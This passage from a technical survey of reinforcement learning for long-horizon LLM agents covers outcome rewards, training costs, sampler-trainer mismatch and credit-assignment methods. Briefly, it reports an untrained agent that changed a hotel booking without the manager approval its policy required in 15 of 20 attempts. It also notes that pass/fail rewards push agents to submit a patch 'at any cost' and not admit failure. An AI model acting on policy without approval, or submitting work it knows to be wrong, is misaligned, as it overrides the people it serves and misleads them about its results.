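| After warm start | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After first stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

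The first stage produced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The second stage added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but made no clear difference on the newer issues, where the standard error is about 1.5 points. Some of the 3.3-point gain may come from a larger context limit rather than training, because the final model was tested with 131,000 tokens and the earlier versions with 65,000.

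Golubev and colleagues list two other agents from the same period that were trained without a stronger teacher. On the same benchmark, one with 32 billion parameters rose from 23.0% to 42.2%, while one with 14 billion rose only from 18.0% to 21.6%.

Golubev and colleagues describe the sparse reward as a fundamental challenge, because applying one advantage to thousands of tokens can make the updates noisy and inefficient. They suggest three possible remedies for future work:

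- rewards for intermediate achievements, such as passing some of the tests
- a critic that estimates the advantage of each step
- several rollouts that continue from the same partial trajectory, so that differences in the result reflect later decisions

They also point out that the reward encourages an agent to submit a patch "at any cost". The agent earns 0 whether it admits that it has no solution or submits a wrong one, so it has no reason to be cautious.

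### The scale of training in 2026

Training for MiMo-V2.6 used about eight times as many rollouts per step as the first stage of that experiment. Each step included 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts, and generated 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. Coding made up 68% of the tasks.

*MiMo-V2.6* puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for Pro, the larger model, and $0.9 million for Flash. During this training, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long development tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

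| Activity | Share of cost | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 43.8% | $1.14 million |
| Updating the model | 43.5% | $1.13 million |
| Grading | 12.7% | $0.33 million |

Xiaomi's timeline shows 30 training steps. If the $2.6 million covers exactly those steps, each rollout cost about $3.50, including its share of training and grading. A group of 16 failures would then waste more than $50 of computing, although generating the rollouts accounts for less than half of that.

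Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing power than pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. One of the larger runs trained a model called Beam on more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, using about 10,500 GPUs.

The improvement in MiMo-V2.6 also carried over to unfamiliar harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its history. In a separate training experiment, the average DeepSWE score in three harnesses that Xiaomi had not used for training rose from about 50% to 66%. This makes it less likely that the agent had only learned to work with one set of tools. But the gains don't show the effect of the tests alone, because a grading agent that compared successful solutions also influenced the training.

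Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses a simpler formula. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward as

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails, $C$ is its cost, and $\lambda_e$ sets the penalty for a given level of effort. Users can choose between effort levels, and a single training run covers all of them. If $\lambda_e$ were 0.05 per dollar, an extra dollar of work would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

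Cognition matches each penalty $\lambda_e$ to the slope of the original model's cost-performance curve. Let $p(C)$ be the model's success rate at cost $C$. The expected reward is $p(C) - \lambda_e C$, which is highest where $p'(C) = \lambda_e$. If the penalty equals the slope at the model's current effort level, the model gains little from becoming cheaper or more thorough alone. To increase its reward, it has to solve more tasks at the same cost or the same number at a lower cost.

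The formula also subtracts cost from the reward for failed rollouts, so the failure with the lowest cost gets the highest reward among the failures in its group. On very hard tasks, this could encourage an agent to give up early. Xiaomi's length penalty avoids this problem because it applies only to successful rollouts, and only when enough of the group has succeeded.

SWE-2 began as Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning for coding. Cognition's training raised its score on DeepSWE from 68.5% to 73.0% and on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, from 44.2% to 50.0%. On FrontierCode, SWE-2 averages 53 steps per run at medium effort and 98 at the highest setting. A reward for the final result, minus cost, can therefore still improve an agent that works for about a hundred steps. However, this agent already solved a large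 share of the tasks before the training, so its successes were not rare.

### Rewarding the final state of a database

Microsoft has applied the same kind of reward to office work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built ThinkingBox, a simulated workplace in which an agent talks to a customer or colleague and changes records in a database. The verifier checks the final state of that database, for example whether the agent updated the right booking and left unrelated records alone. As in software repair, the agent earns 1 at the end only if every check succeeds. For some tasks, the checks also cover the agent's final message. Hugging Face hosts a version of the environment, and its *OpenEnv documentation* states that technical breakdowns never count as task failures. If a server crash were scored 0, training would discourage whatever the agent had been doing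 at the time.

Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO. Its share of successful attempts across 507 test tasks rose from 51.70% to 60.78%. Kundu and Milletari (2026) explain in *ThinkingBox* that the training took only 50 steps and mainly made the agent more consistent. The number of tasks it completed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. In one task, company policy required a manager's approval before changing a $1,450 hotel booking. The original model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, and the trained model never did.

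However, the agent did not become able to solve a wider range of tasks. The number of tasks with at least one success in 20 attempts fell slightly, from 453 to 446, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary from the Korean PyTorch community. In Golubev and colleagues' work, by contrast, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 43.0% to 58.4% during reinforcement learning. Their agent had much more room to improve on this measure, since the ThinkingBox model could already solve 89% of its tasks at least once.

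The ThinkingBox result was easier to obtain than one on long coding tasks, partly because its tasks are short. The average in each of the five business areas is between 4.4 and 8.8 actions. Microsoft also selected 187 training tasks on which the original model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so that most groups would give a learning signal from the start. Its accounts differ on how far the skill transferred. Microsoft describes the test as outside the training distribution in its blog post, but as new tasks from the same business areas in the notes published with the code.

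### What long rollouts demand of the machinery

Yang and colleagues start 560 rollouts for each batch, train on the first 512 to finish and cancel the rest to avoid waiting for the slowest. This removes some of the longest rollouts from the training data.

Discarding long attempts can also change what the agent learns. Golubev and colleagues found that many of their overlong attempts came from agents stuck in loops. If developers discard these attempts, the agent never receives a penalty for looping and may do it more often.

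Xiaomi interrupts unfinished rollouts instead. Once a batch is full, the system pauses the remaining attempts, updates the model and lets the new version continue them. Different parts of one rollout can therefore come from different versions of the model, and Xiaomi allows a delay of up to four updates. The new version must reprocess a rollout's whole history before continuing it. To compute the ratio $\rho_t$, Xiaomi uses the probability recorded when the model wrote each token, so the comparison is always with the version that wrote that token.

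Even without any delay, the software that generates the rollouts (the sampler) and the software that updates the model (the trainer) can be mismatched. One cause is converting tokens to text and back. A model may write "unittest" as two tokens, "unit" and "test", but when the harness saves them as text and converts the text back, it may produce a single token. The trainer would then adjust the probability of a token that the model never chose, and every later token would have a slightly different history.

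Yang and colleagues avoid this by saving the original token numbers and passing them directly to the trainer, a method they call token-in, token-out. They checked 1,402 training samples and found no altered tokens among those that contributed to the update.

Another cause affects mixture-of-experts models. Every layer of these models contains many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The T1 model selects 8 of 256 experts in each of 48 layers, and the experts hold more than 95% of its parameters. The sampler and trainer perform the same calculations in slightly different ways, which can be enough to swap the eighth-ranked expert for the ninth. The update then changes experts that were not used to generate the token.

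Routing replay solves this by recording the sampler's choice of experts and using the same experts in training. For T1, the record takes up about 1.5 kilobytes per token, or 48 megabytes for a rollout of 33,000 tokens, and adds less than 3% overhead to rollout generation.

Xiaomi also uses routing replay, but it found that changing the router during training made the load across experts uneven. Within 20 steps, the share of experts that received less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22%. Restoring the router's original parameters brought the balance back without changing benchmark scores, so Xiaomi kept the router fixed for the main run.

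The remaining disagreement can be measured as the average difference in log-probability over the $N$ tokens that the model wrote:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left|\log \pi_{\text{trainer}}(a_j \mid s_j) - \log \pi_{\text{sampler}}(a_j \mid s_j)\right|$$

In T1, exact token reuse and routing replay together reduced this gap from 0.021 to 0.013, so a typical token's probability differed by about 1.3% instead of 2.1%. Part of the remaining gap is expected, because the trainer is one update ahead of the sampler.

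If these differences were independent and normally distributed, an average gap of 0.021 would typically change the probability of a 10,000-token sequence by a factor of about 14, and a gap of 0.013 by a factor of about 5. The training method limits the ratio for each token separately, so it never uses these factors directly, but they illustrate why a gap that hardly matters for a short answer can matter for an agent.

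### Why a mismatch can look like a bad reward

Scores can stop rising or begin to fall because a single result at the end contains too little information. They can also do so because of a mismatch between sampler and trainer, even when the test results are correct. As rollouts get longer, this mismatch tends to get worse and credit becomes harder to assign, so comparing short and long tasks can't separate the two causes.

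Golubev and colleagues encountered this problem when they upgraded their sampling software partway through training. The new version silently switched on filters that exclude unlikely tokens. Test scores improved at first, but performance declined after five to ten more iterations.

The filters had changed the sampling probabilities, but the trainer did not account for this. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.10, and the filter removes other tokens with a combined probability of 0.20. The sampler then chooses the token with a probability of $0.10/0.80 = 0.125$. If an update raises the model's own probability to 0.12, the trainer calculates a ratio of $0.12/0.10 = 1.2$, when the correct ratio is $0.12/0.125 = 0.96$. The trainer's ratio indicates a large increase, although the token is slightly less likely than it was during sampling.

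Performance recovered once Golubev and colleagues switched the filters off, without changing the reward. Xiaomi keeps a similar filter but records which tokens it allowed, so the trainer can apply the same restriction.

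## How much can one result teach about a hundred turns?

Even when the sampler and the trainer agree exactly, the learning algorithm still has to work out which turns caused the result. This is the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it and gives the length of agent rollouts as 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup for SWE-bench, the average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

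### Equal credit is correct on average

The credit a turn deserves is the difference it makes to the expected result. Let $V(s_t)$ be the chance of success before turn $t$, and $Q(s_t, a_t)$ the chance once the agent has chosen action $a_t$. The turn's true advantage is then

$$A_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

If choosing the right file raises the agent's chance of success from 20% to 50%, that choice should get a credit of +0.3. If the agent then runs one failing test instead of the whole suite and its chance stays at 50%, that second choice should get 0.

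GRPO has no estimate of these values and uses the advantage $\hat{A}$ of the whole rollout for every turn:

$$\hat{g} = \hat{A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t, \qquad u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This looks crude, but it gives the right answer on average. When a choice has no effect on the result, $\hat{A}$ does not depend on it, so its average contribution is the average of $\hat{A}$ times the average of $u_t$. The second average is always zero, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1:

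$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Some successful rollouts run the single test and others the whole suite, so over many rollouts the updates favoring each choice cancel out. The effects of luck in later turns also cancel out. As *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out, a correct action can still end in failure because of a later mistake, and the update then discourages that action. But correct actions lead to success more often than wrong ones, so on average the updates still reinforce them.

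*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) calls turns that affect the result critical and the others routine. It proves that routine turns contribute nothing to the expected update under GRPO. With any finite number of rollouts, however, their contributions don't fully cancel, and the remainder adds noise to the update.

### What the noise costs

Suppose a task consists of 100 independent two-way choices, and the agent is equally likely to take either option in each. Only one choice affects whether the agent succeeds. Its worse option gives a 10% chance of success and its better option 20%, so the average is 15%. Each choice has its own parameter, the log-odds of one option, and the parameter's $u$ is $+\tfrac12$ if the agent takes that option and $-\tfrac12$ if it takes the other. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the advantage be the reward minus 0.15, without dividing by the standard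 deviation.

For the choice that matters, the average contribution of one rollout is

$$\tfrac12 (0.20 - 0.15)\left(\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12 (0.10 - 0.15)\left(-\tfrac12\right) = 0.025$$

The variance of the reward is $0.15 \times 0.85 = 0.1275$, and $u^2$ is always $\tfrac14$, so the mean square of the contribution is 0.031875. Subtracting the squared average gives a variance of $0.031875 - 0.025^2 = 0.03125$. The contribution from each of the other 99 choices averages zero, so its variance is 0.031875.

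Averaging over $N$ rollouts divides the variance by $N$. The signal is as large as the noise when $N$ equals the variance divided by the squared average:

$$N_{\text{one choice}} = \frac{0.03125}{0.025^2} = 50 \qquad\qquad N_{\text{whole update}} = \frac{0.03125 + 99 \times 0.031875}{0.025^2} \approx 5{,}100$$

For $T$ choices, the second figure is $51T - 1$ rollouts, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of choices. Ten choices need 509 rollouts and a thousand need about 51,000, although the useful part of the update is the same size in each case. A rollout costs roughly $3.50 for Xiaomi's larger model, so the 5,100 or so rollouts of one task needed for a hundred choices would cost about $18,000.

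The agent can start to improve well before that. After 50 rollouts, the parameter that matters moves in the right direction about 84% of the time. The other 99 parameters move randomly. These random moves do no direct harm in the example, but they use up part of the change that developers can safely make in one update, and they teach the agent arbitrary preferences.

An agent that has settled its routine choices produces much less noise. If it takes one option 99% of the time in each of the 99 irrelevant choices, the average of $u^2$ for those choices falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, and the whole update needs about 250 rollouts instead of 5,100. This is one reason Pernot and Retault treat their scaling law as an upper limit.

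Pernot and Retault tested the law in an artificial task where the agent has to choose the correct door several times, with a fixed number of harmless choices between doors. They compared GRPO-style updates, which give every turn equal credit, with updates that used an accurate value for each turn. The second method's signal-to-noise ratio was 2.3 times that of the first with no harmless choices, and 17.4 times with 50 per door. The effect on learning was smaller. To reach an average reward of 0.9, the GRPO-style updates needed about twice as many training steps as the second method with 50 harmless choices per door, and about the same number with none. The experiment used a small network rather than a language-model agent, and nobody has measured what share of a real agent's turns is critical.

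In their result, the problem comes from routine turns rather than from length itself. If most turns matter, even a method with a critic, such as PPO, gets noisier as the task gets longer. *SocialRL* (2026) derives this for conversations, where any turn may bring acceptance or rejection. In that case, the gap between GRPO and PPO, relative to PPO's own noise, can grow, shrink or stay the same with length.

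A small experiment with Sudoku puzzles fits the prediction that longer tasks are harder for this kind of training. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared policy-gradient methods with evolution strategies, which make one random change to all the weights for an entire rollout and then move the weights towards the changes that scored well. The noise from these changes does not add up over turns. The two approaches were competitive when the agent had to fill 5 or 10 cells, but with 15 cells evolution strategies solved 12.5 percentage points more puzzles than the best GRPO run. The test set contained only 32 puzzles, so the difference was four puzzles.

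Too much noise can also end a training run. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned for hundreds of steps until high variance made the size of their updates surge and their scores collapsed. A baseline that gives more weight to noisier rollouts prevented the collapse, and with it groups of 4 rollouts performed as well as groups of 32. At least some of the noise therefore comes from how developers process the final reward, and they can reduce it without adding other rewards.

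### Parameters shared between turns

A language model uses the same weights to produce the command at every turn, which can make it either harder or easier to learn from a single reward at the end.

Suppose one parameter controls all 100 choices in the example, and still only one choice matters. Noise from the other 99 now affects the same parameter as the signal, so training that parameter takes 5,100 rollouts instead of 50.

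Sharing parameters helps when the same habit is useful at many turns. In a version of the example where each good choice adds 0.1 percentage points, success rises from 10% with no good choices to 20% with a hundred. With separate parameters, each signal is 0.00025, and each choice needs about 510,000 rollouts. With one shared parameter, the hundred signals add up to 0.025 while the noise grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so about 5,100 rollouts are enough.

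A reward at the end is therefore better suited to teaching a general habit, such as reading an error message before editing, than the right decision at one particular point. Tasks also share the same model weights, so all of the roughly 25,000 rollouts in one of Xiaomi's batches can help teach a habit that is useful everywhere, but only 16 of them can help teach anything specific to one task.

### How averaging by length changes the lesson

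The cancellation of irrelevant turns also depends on giving their tokens the same weight in every rollout, which the original GRPO loss does not do because it averages within each rollout first. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps this averaging in its own objective. Leaving out clipping, the GRPO update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{L_i} \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \hat{A}_i\, u_{i,t}$$

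where $L_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout $i$. Each token has a weight of $\hat{A}_i / (G L_i)$. If turns are equally long, the edit that fixed the bug therefore gets only a tenth as much reinforcement in a successful rollout of 100 turns as in one of 10.

If all rollouts had the same length, dividing by length would only rescale the update, and a higher learning rate would make up for it. When lengths differ, it introduces a bias. Suppose an agent has no chance of success left at turn 20, and is equally likely to submit a wrong answer or continue until turn 100. Both rollouts fail, with an advantage of -0.58 in a group with two successes out of eight. With equal weights, the pushes against submitting and against continuing would cancel. Dividing by length makes the push against submitting five times as strong, so the agent learns to continue pointlessly. When success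 is already certain, the bias reverses and favours finishing quickly.

DAPO's averaging removes this bias, and so does the GRPO loss that Zheng and colleagues use, which sums over turns without dividing by their number. But with both methods, long rollouts contribute more of the update's noise.

### How small errors add up

Length also affects how often the agent succeeds. If every turn has to be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$ regardless of the others, its chance of completing $T$ turns is $p^T$. An agent that is 99% reliable at each turn completes 100 turns only 37% of the time.

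| Reliability per turn | 10 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 97% | 74% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

This model underestimates success in most coding and security work, where an agent can undo an edit or try another command. If the agent makes an error in 1% of turns but repairs nine out of ten errors, 0.1% of turns leave an error unrepaired, and its success rate over 100 turns is 90% instead of 37%.

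A low success rate weakens the learning signal. *h1* (2025) derives a signal-to-noise measure for tasks with a chain of necessary steps. When the later steps are unlikely to succeed, the measure is proportional to the number of rollouts times the success rate. In that case, a task the agent solves 1% of the time needs about ten times as many rollouts to reach the same value as one it solves 10% of the time.

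Shared parameters partly offset this, because a small improvement in reliability applies to every turn. Raising it from 99% to 99.5% increases success over 100 turns from 37% to 61%. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, show that if one parameter controls all the steps, the average signal from the final result is proportional to $T p^T$. When that parameter is the log-odds of a correct step, the full expression is

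$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\, p^T = T p^T (1 - p)$$

At 99% reliability, this rises from 0.09 for 10 turns to 0.37 for 100 turns, then falls to 0.03 for 500. At 95%, it peaks at around 20 turns and falls to 0.03 by 100. How long a task can be before a final reward stops being useful therefore depends on how reliable the agent already is.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles with a reward only for complete success. Its score on Sudoku rose from 3.9% to 48.4%, so a low starting rate did not prevent learning. Its score on Minesweeper rose only from 0.8% to 3.9%.

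### At most one bit per rollout

A separate argument concerns the amount of information in the result, however cleverly an algorithm uses it. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, a yes-or-no verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At 15% the verdict carries 0.61 bits and at 1% only 0.08, for a rollout that may contain 100,000 tokens.

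John Schulman and colleagues made this argument in September 2025 in *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of a method that trains a small set of added parameters. An update is the product of the advantage and a gradient that depends only on what the model wrote. The model's text contains no new information about which behaviour the verifier rewards, so all of that information has to come through the advantage. This also answers the objection, recorded in *sft v rl* (2025), that a gradient has many components and might carry more than one bit. Everything those components convey about the task comes from a single number, the advantage.

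Schulman and colleagues tested a prediction that follows from this argument. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yields at most 320,000 bits of information, so an add-on with 3 million parameters should have ample room for what the model learns. In their tests, training the add-on worked as well as training the full model. They add that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since an agent that also learned to predict its environment's responses could get more information from each attempt.

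The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that predicting the next token of ordinary text provides about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training, while an agent's entire million-token rollout provides less than 1 bit. The rollout therefore yields around a million times less information per unit of computing. Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce great depth in the skills that developers train, but less of the breadth that pre-training gave. He also acknowledges that these figures are upper limits, and that knowing whether a task succeeded may be worth far more than knowing the next word of a random web page.

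The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel added the effect of the success rate in *bits per sample*, also from 2025. A model that is given the right answer learns more when it was unlikely to find that answer itself, whereas a model that is only told whether it was right learns almost nothing if it is nearly always wrong. Updates are also erratic at low success rates, because most batches contain no success and an occasional success produces a large jump.

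Even 0.61 bits overstates what the verdict reveals about a particular decision, because most of it reflects luck. In the example with 100 choices, the information that one result gives about the choice that matters is

$$H(0.15) - \tfrac12\left[H(0.10) + H(0.20)\right] \approx 0.014 \text{ bits}$$

Identifying which of the 100 choices matters, and which of its two options is better, takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits of information, so an ideal learner would need at least about 530 rollouts. The figure of 5,100 rollouts from the noise calculation concerns the quality of the whole update instead, but both figures are far above the 8 or 16 attempts in a typical group.

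The main reply is that a few bits can be enough when the model only has to select among things it can already do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of eight trained models conveys at most 3 bits, and notes that a single bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one. The number of bits therefore does not limit the size of the improvement.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained only 13 numbers, 208 bits in total, in a model with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised training with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Their explanation is that features that affect the reward accumulate over repeated samples and the others average out, much as routine turns cancel, whereas a model that imitates a worked solution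 has to learn its irrelevant details too. However, these were school mathematics problems with a single answer, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen similar ones in pre-training.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) applies the same reasoning to training in general. Pre-training supplies far more bits than a final reward, but most of them concern the exact wording of text, while every bit of the reward concerns the task. This would explain why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. But the essay also argues that a final reward, because it carries so few bits, can move a model only a short way from what it already does. Developers therefore first train the model on large amounts of text that resembles the agent's work, so that it succeeds reasonably often before reinforcement learning begins.

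## Can credit be given to single turns?

If we knew how much each turn had changed the agent's chance of success, routine turns would add no noise. Verifiers don't measure this, so researchers have to estimate it from a second network, rollouts that pass through the same state, extra rollouts, the model's own probabilities, or the separate conditions that a verifier checks. Most of the evidence comes from simulated household, shopping and search tasks, and only a little from coding.

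### Predicting the result with a critic

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) turns the predictions of PPO's critic, $V(s_t)$, into advantages. It starts with the change in the prediction from one token to the next, plus any reward received in between:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

It then adds the later changes with decreasing weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

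The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards worth less, and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate depends on later events instead of the critic's next prediction. If both are 1, the sum reduces to $R - V(s_t)$, the result minus the prediction. If $\lambda$ is 0, a token's advantage is just the immediate change in the prediction. This estimate has little noise but is only as accurate as the critic.

A discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ is common in reinforcement learning, but it fails when applied to every token of a long rollout. A success worth 1 at token 10,000 would be worth $0.99^{10{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-44}$ at the first token, so the opening turns would receive practically no credit. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 solves this, but $\lambda$ can cause a similar problem. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the change at the final token has a weight of only 0.006 in the credit for a token 100 places earlier.

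Even a per-turn discount on the reward can hurt performance. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents without a critic on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday applications. Removing a discount of 0.95 per turn raised the share of completed tasks by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. With the discount, the same early action received less reward when the successful attempt took more turns, so the agents learned to take fewer turns and failed more of the medium and hard tasks.

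The best test of a critic on coding comes from Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SAO, uses one rollout per task. GRPO has to wait for the slowest rollout in each group, whereas a critic supplies the baseline for a single rollout as soon as it finishes. This makes the accuracy of the critic essential, and Hou and colleagues took several steps to improve it:

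- They trained the critic on a large amount of data before reinforcement learning began.
- They updated it twice for every update of the policy.
- They froze its attention layers, which had caused most of the instability in its training.
- They connected the last token of each action directly to the first token of the next, so the critic never has to predict a value in the middle of a tool's output.

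They also set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5L)$, where $L$ is the length of the rollout. The change at the final token then has a weight of about 0.51 at the first token, however long the rollout is.

Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to repair software in up to 300 turns. Its score on SWE-bench Verified was 23.0% before training, 27.0% after GRPO and 29.8% after SAO. Both methods ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much since the rollout. Without this restriction, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps.

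The 2.8-point difference is 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and better credit may not explain all of it, because the batches also differed. Each SAO batch contained 128 different tasks, while each GRPO batch contained 16 tasks with eight rollouts each. However, Hou and colleagues also tried single rollouts with a simpler baseline, the average of a task's eight most recent rewards. This baseline performed clearly worse than the critic, which suggests that the critic's predictions contributed to the improvement.

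A critic roughly doubles the memory the models take up in training, but developers still use critics at large scale. Hou and colleagues report that SAO helped train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, and Tencent's T1 also had a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that single-rollout training can work without a critic by comparing rewards across different tasks. That removes the waiting, but comparing final rewards gives no information about individual turns.

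### Comparing rollouts that pass through the same state

GiGPO, short for group-in-group policy optimisation, needs no critic. It searches a group of rollouts for states that occur more than once and compares what happened after each visit. In its simplest form, the advantage of an action is its return minus the average for that state:

$$A^{\text{step}}(s, a_i) = G_i - \frac{1}{|M(s)|}\sum_{j \in M(s)} G_j$$

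Here $M(s)$ is the set of visits to state $s$, and $G_i$ is the discounted reward that followed visit $i$. Suppose two rollouts of a household task reach the same kitchen with nothing in hand. One opens the fridge and eventually succeeds, while the other walks to the bedroom and fails. Without a discount, opening the fridge gets +0.5 and leaving gets -0.5. GiGPO adds each value to the advantage of its whole rollout.

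The comparison adds very little compute because it needs no extra rollouts, and it worked well in early tests. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a household simulation in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. GiGPO reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO.

Other comparisons are less favourable to GiGPO. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a newer 4-billion-parameter model. GiGPO beat GRPO on ALFWorld, 97.0% to 93.8%, but lost on WebShop, 40.9% to 45.7%. On AppWorld, Ma and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model completed 57.0% of the tasks after training with GiGPO and 75.0% after training with GRPO. Most of that gap came from GiGPO's default discount of 0.95 per turn. Without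 the discount, the GiGPO-trained model completed 74.4%.

Repeated states are much rarer in coding. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that software environments have too many possible states for repeats to be common. Suppose an agent chooses among ten equally likely commands at every turn, and each sequence of commands leads to a different state. The probability that two rollouts share a state after five turns is then $10^{-5}$. A group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is 0.00028. A state visited only once has a step advantage of zero, so GiGPO gives the same credit there as GRPO.

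A looser definition of a state would produce more matches, but they would be less meaningful. If a state included only the files, every rollout that had not yet made an edit would be in the same state. An agent that had found the bug would then match one that had only listed a directory.

### Starting new rollouts from the middle of an attempt

Developers can also measure the value of a state directly by restoring the environment to that state, letting the agent finish the task several times and counting the successes. Repeating this at every turn would take a lot of compute, so Jung and colleagues' method, ProVer, tests only one short segment per group.

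ProVer applies to groups in which some rollouts succeed but fewer than half do. A language model acts as a judge, comparing one success with the failures and choosing up to four consecutive turns that may explain the difference. The system then restores the states immediately before and after this segment and runs eight new continuations from each. The difference in success rates is the estimated advantage:

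$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{V}_{\text{after}} - \hat{V}_{\text{before}}$$

If six of the eight later continuations succeed and two of the eight earlier ones do, $\hat{\Delta}$ is +0.5. ProVer adds this to the advantage of every token in the segment. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is zero or negative, ProVer leaves the GRPO advantage unchanged.

Eight continuations give a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 30% both before and after the segment, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of 0.23. ProVer discards negative estimates but keeps positive ones, so a segment that had no effect would still receive an average bonus of about 0.09.

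Even so, the method improved on GRPO in all six combinations of two small models and three benchmarks: ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task with a search tool. The average rose from 54.1% to 59.4% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 60.1% to 64.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The extra computing alone does not explain this, because ordinary GRPO with the same number of additional rollouts averaged 53.6% and 59.8%. The choice of segment also mattered, since the larger model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO, when segments were chosen at random.

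ProVer generated between 2% and 17% more text than GRPO, and the judge cost between 4 and 11 cents per training step. Long coding tasks would be more expensive. For a segment halfway through a 100-turn rollout, 16 continuations of about 50 turns each would require as many turns as eight complete attempts. Testing one segment would therefore double the work of generating a group of eight, and would cost about $12 at Xiaomi's rollout costs.

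Comparing two branches of a run to measure the effect of one action would also require an exact copy of the environment. Zhang shows that this comparison gives an unbiased estimate if both branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same conditions. Giving the model the earlier text again does not restore the files, running processes or installed packages. Zhang proves that it can be impossible to tell from text and results alone whether an action helped or did harm.

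### Using the model's own probabilities

Language models assign a probability to any piece of text, so developers can measure whether a turn made the right answer easier to predict. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, did this for agents that search the web. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model scores the known correct answer. Let $\bar{\ell}_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, and let $d_k = -\bar{\ell}_k + \epsilon$ be the remaining gap, with a small constant $\epsilon$. The credit for the next call is

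$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap earns $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2. A call that adds nothing useful earns about 0, and one that leads away from the answer earns negative credit. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so extra searches cannot increase the total unless they bring the answer closer.

A search often returns just a list of links, and the answer becomes more predictable only when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with the credits of the next two calls, giving less weight to the later ones. It adds this average to the usual GRPO advantage.

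On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web research with a fixed collection of documents, TRACE scored 35.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and GRPO scored 30.0%. With a 30-billion-parameter model, they scored 42.6% and 36.4% respectively. GiGPO scored below GRPO for both models. Agents could make up to 60 tool calls in training, more than in most of these studies, but the controlled comparisons use single training runs.

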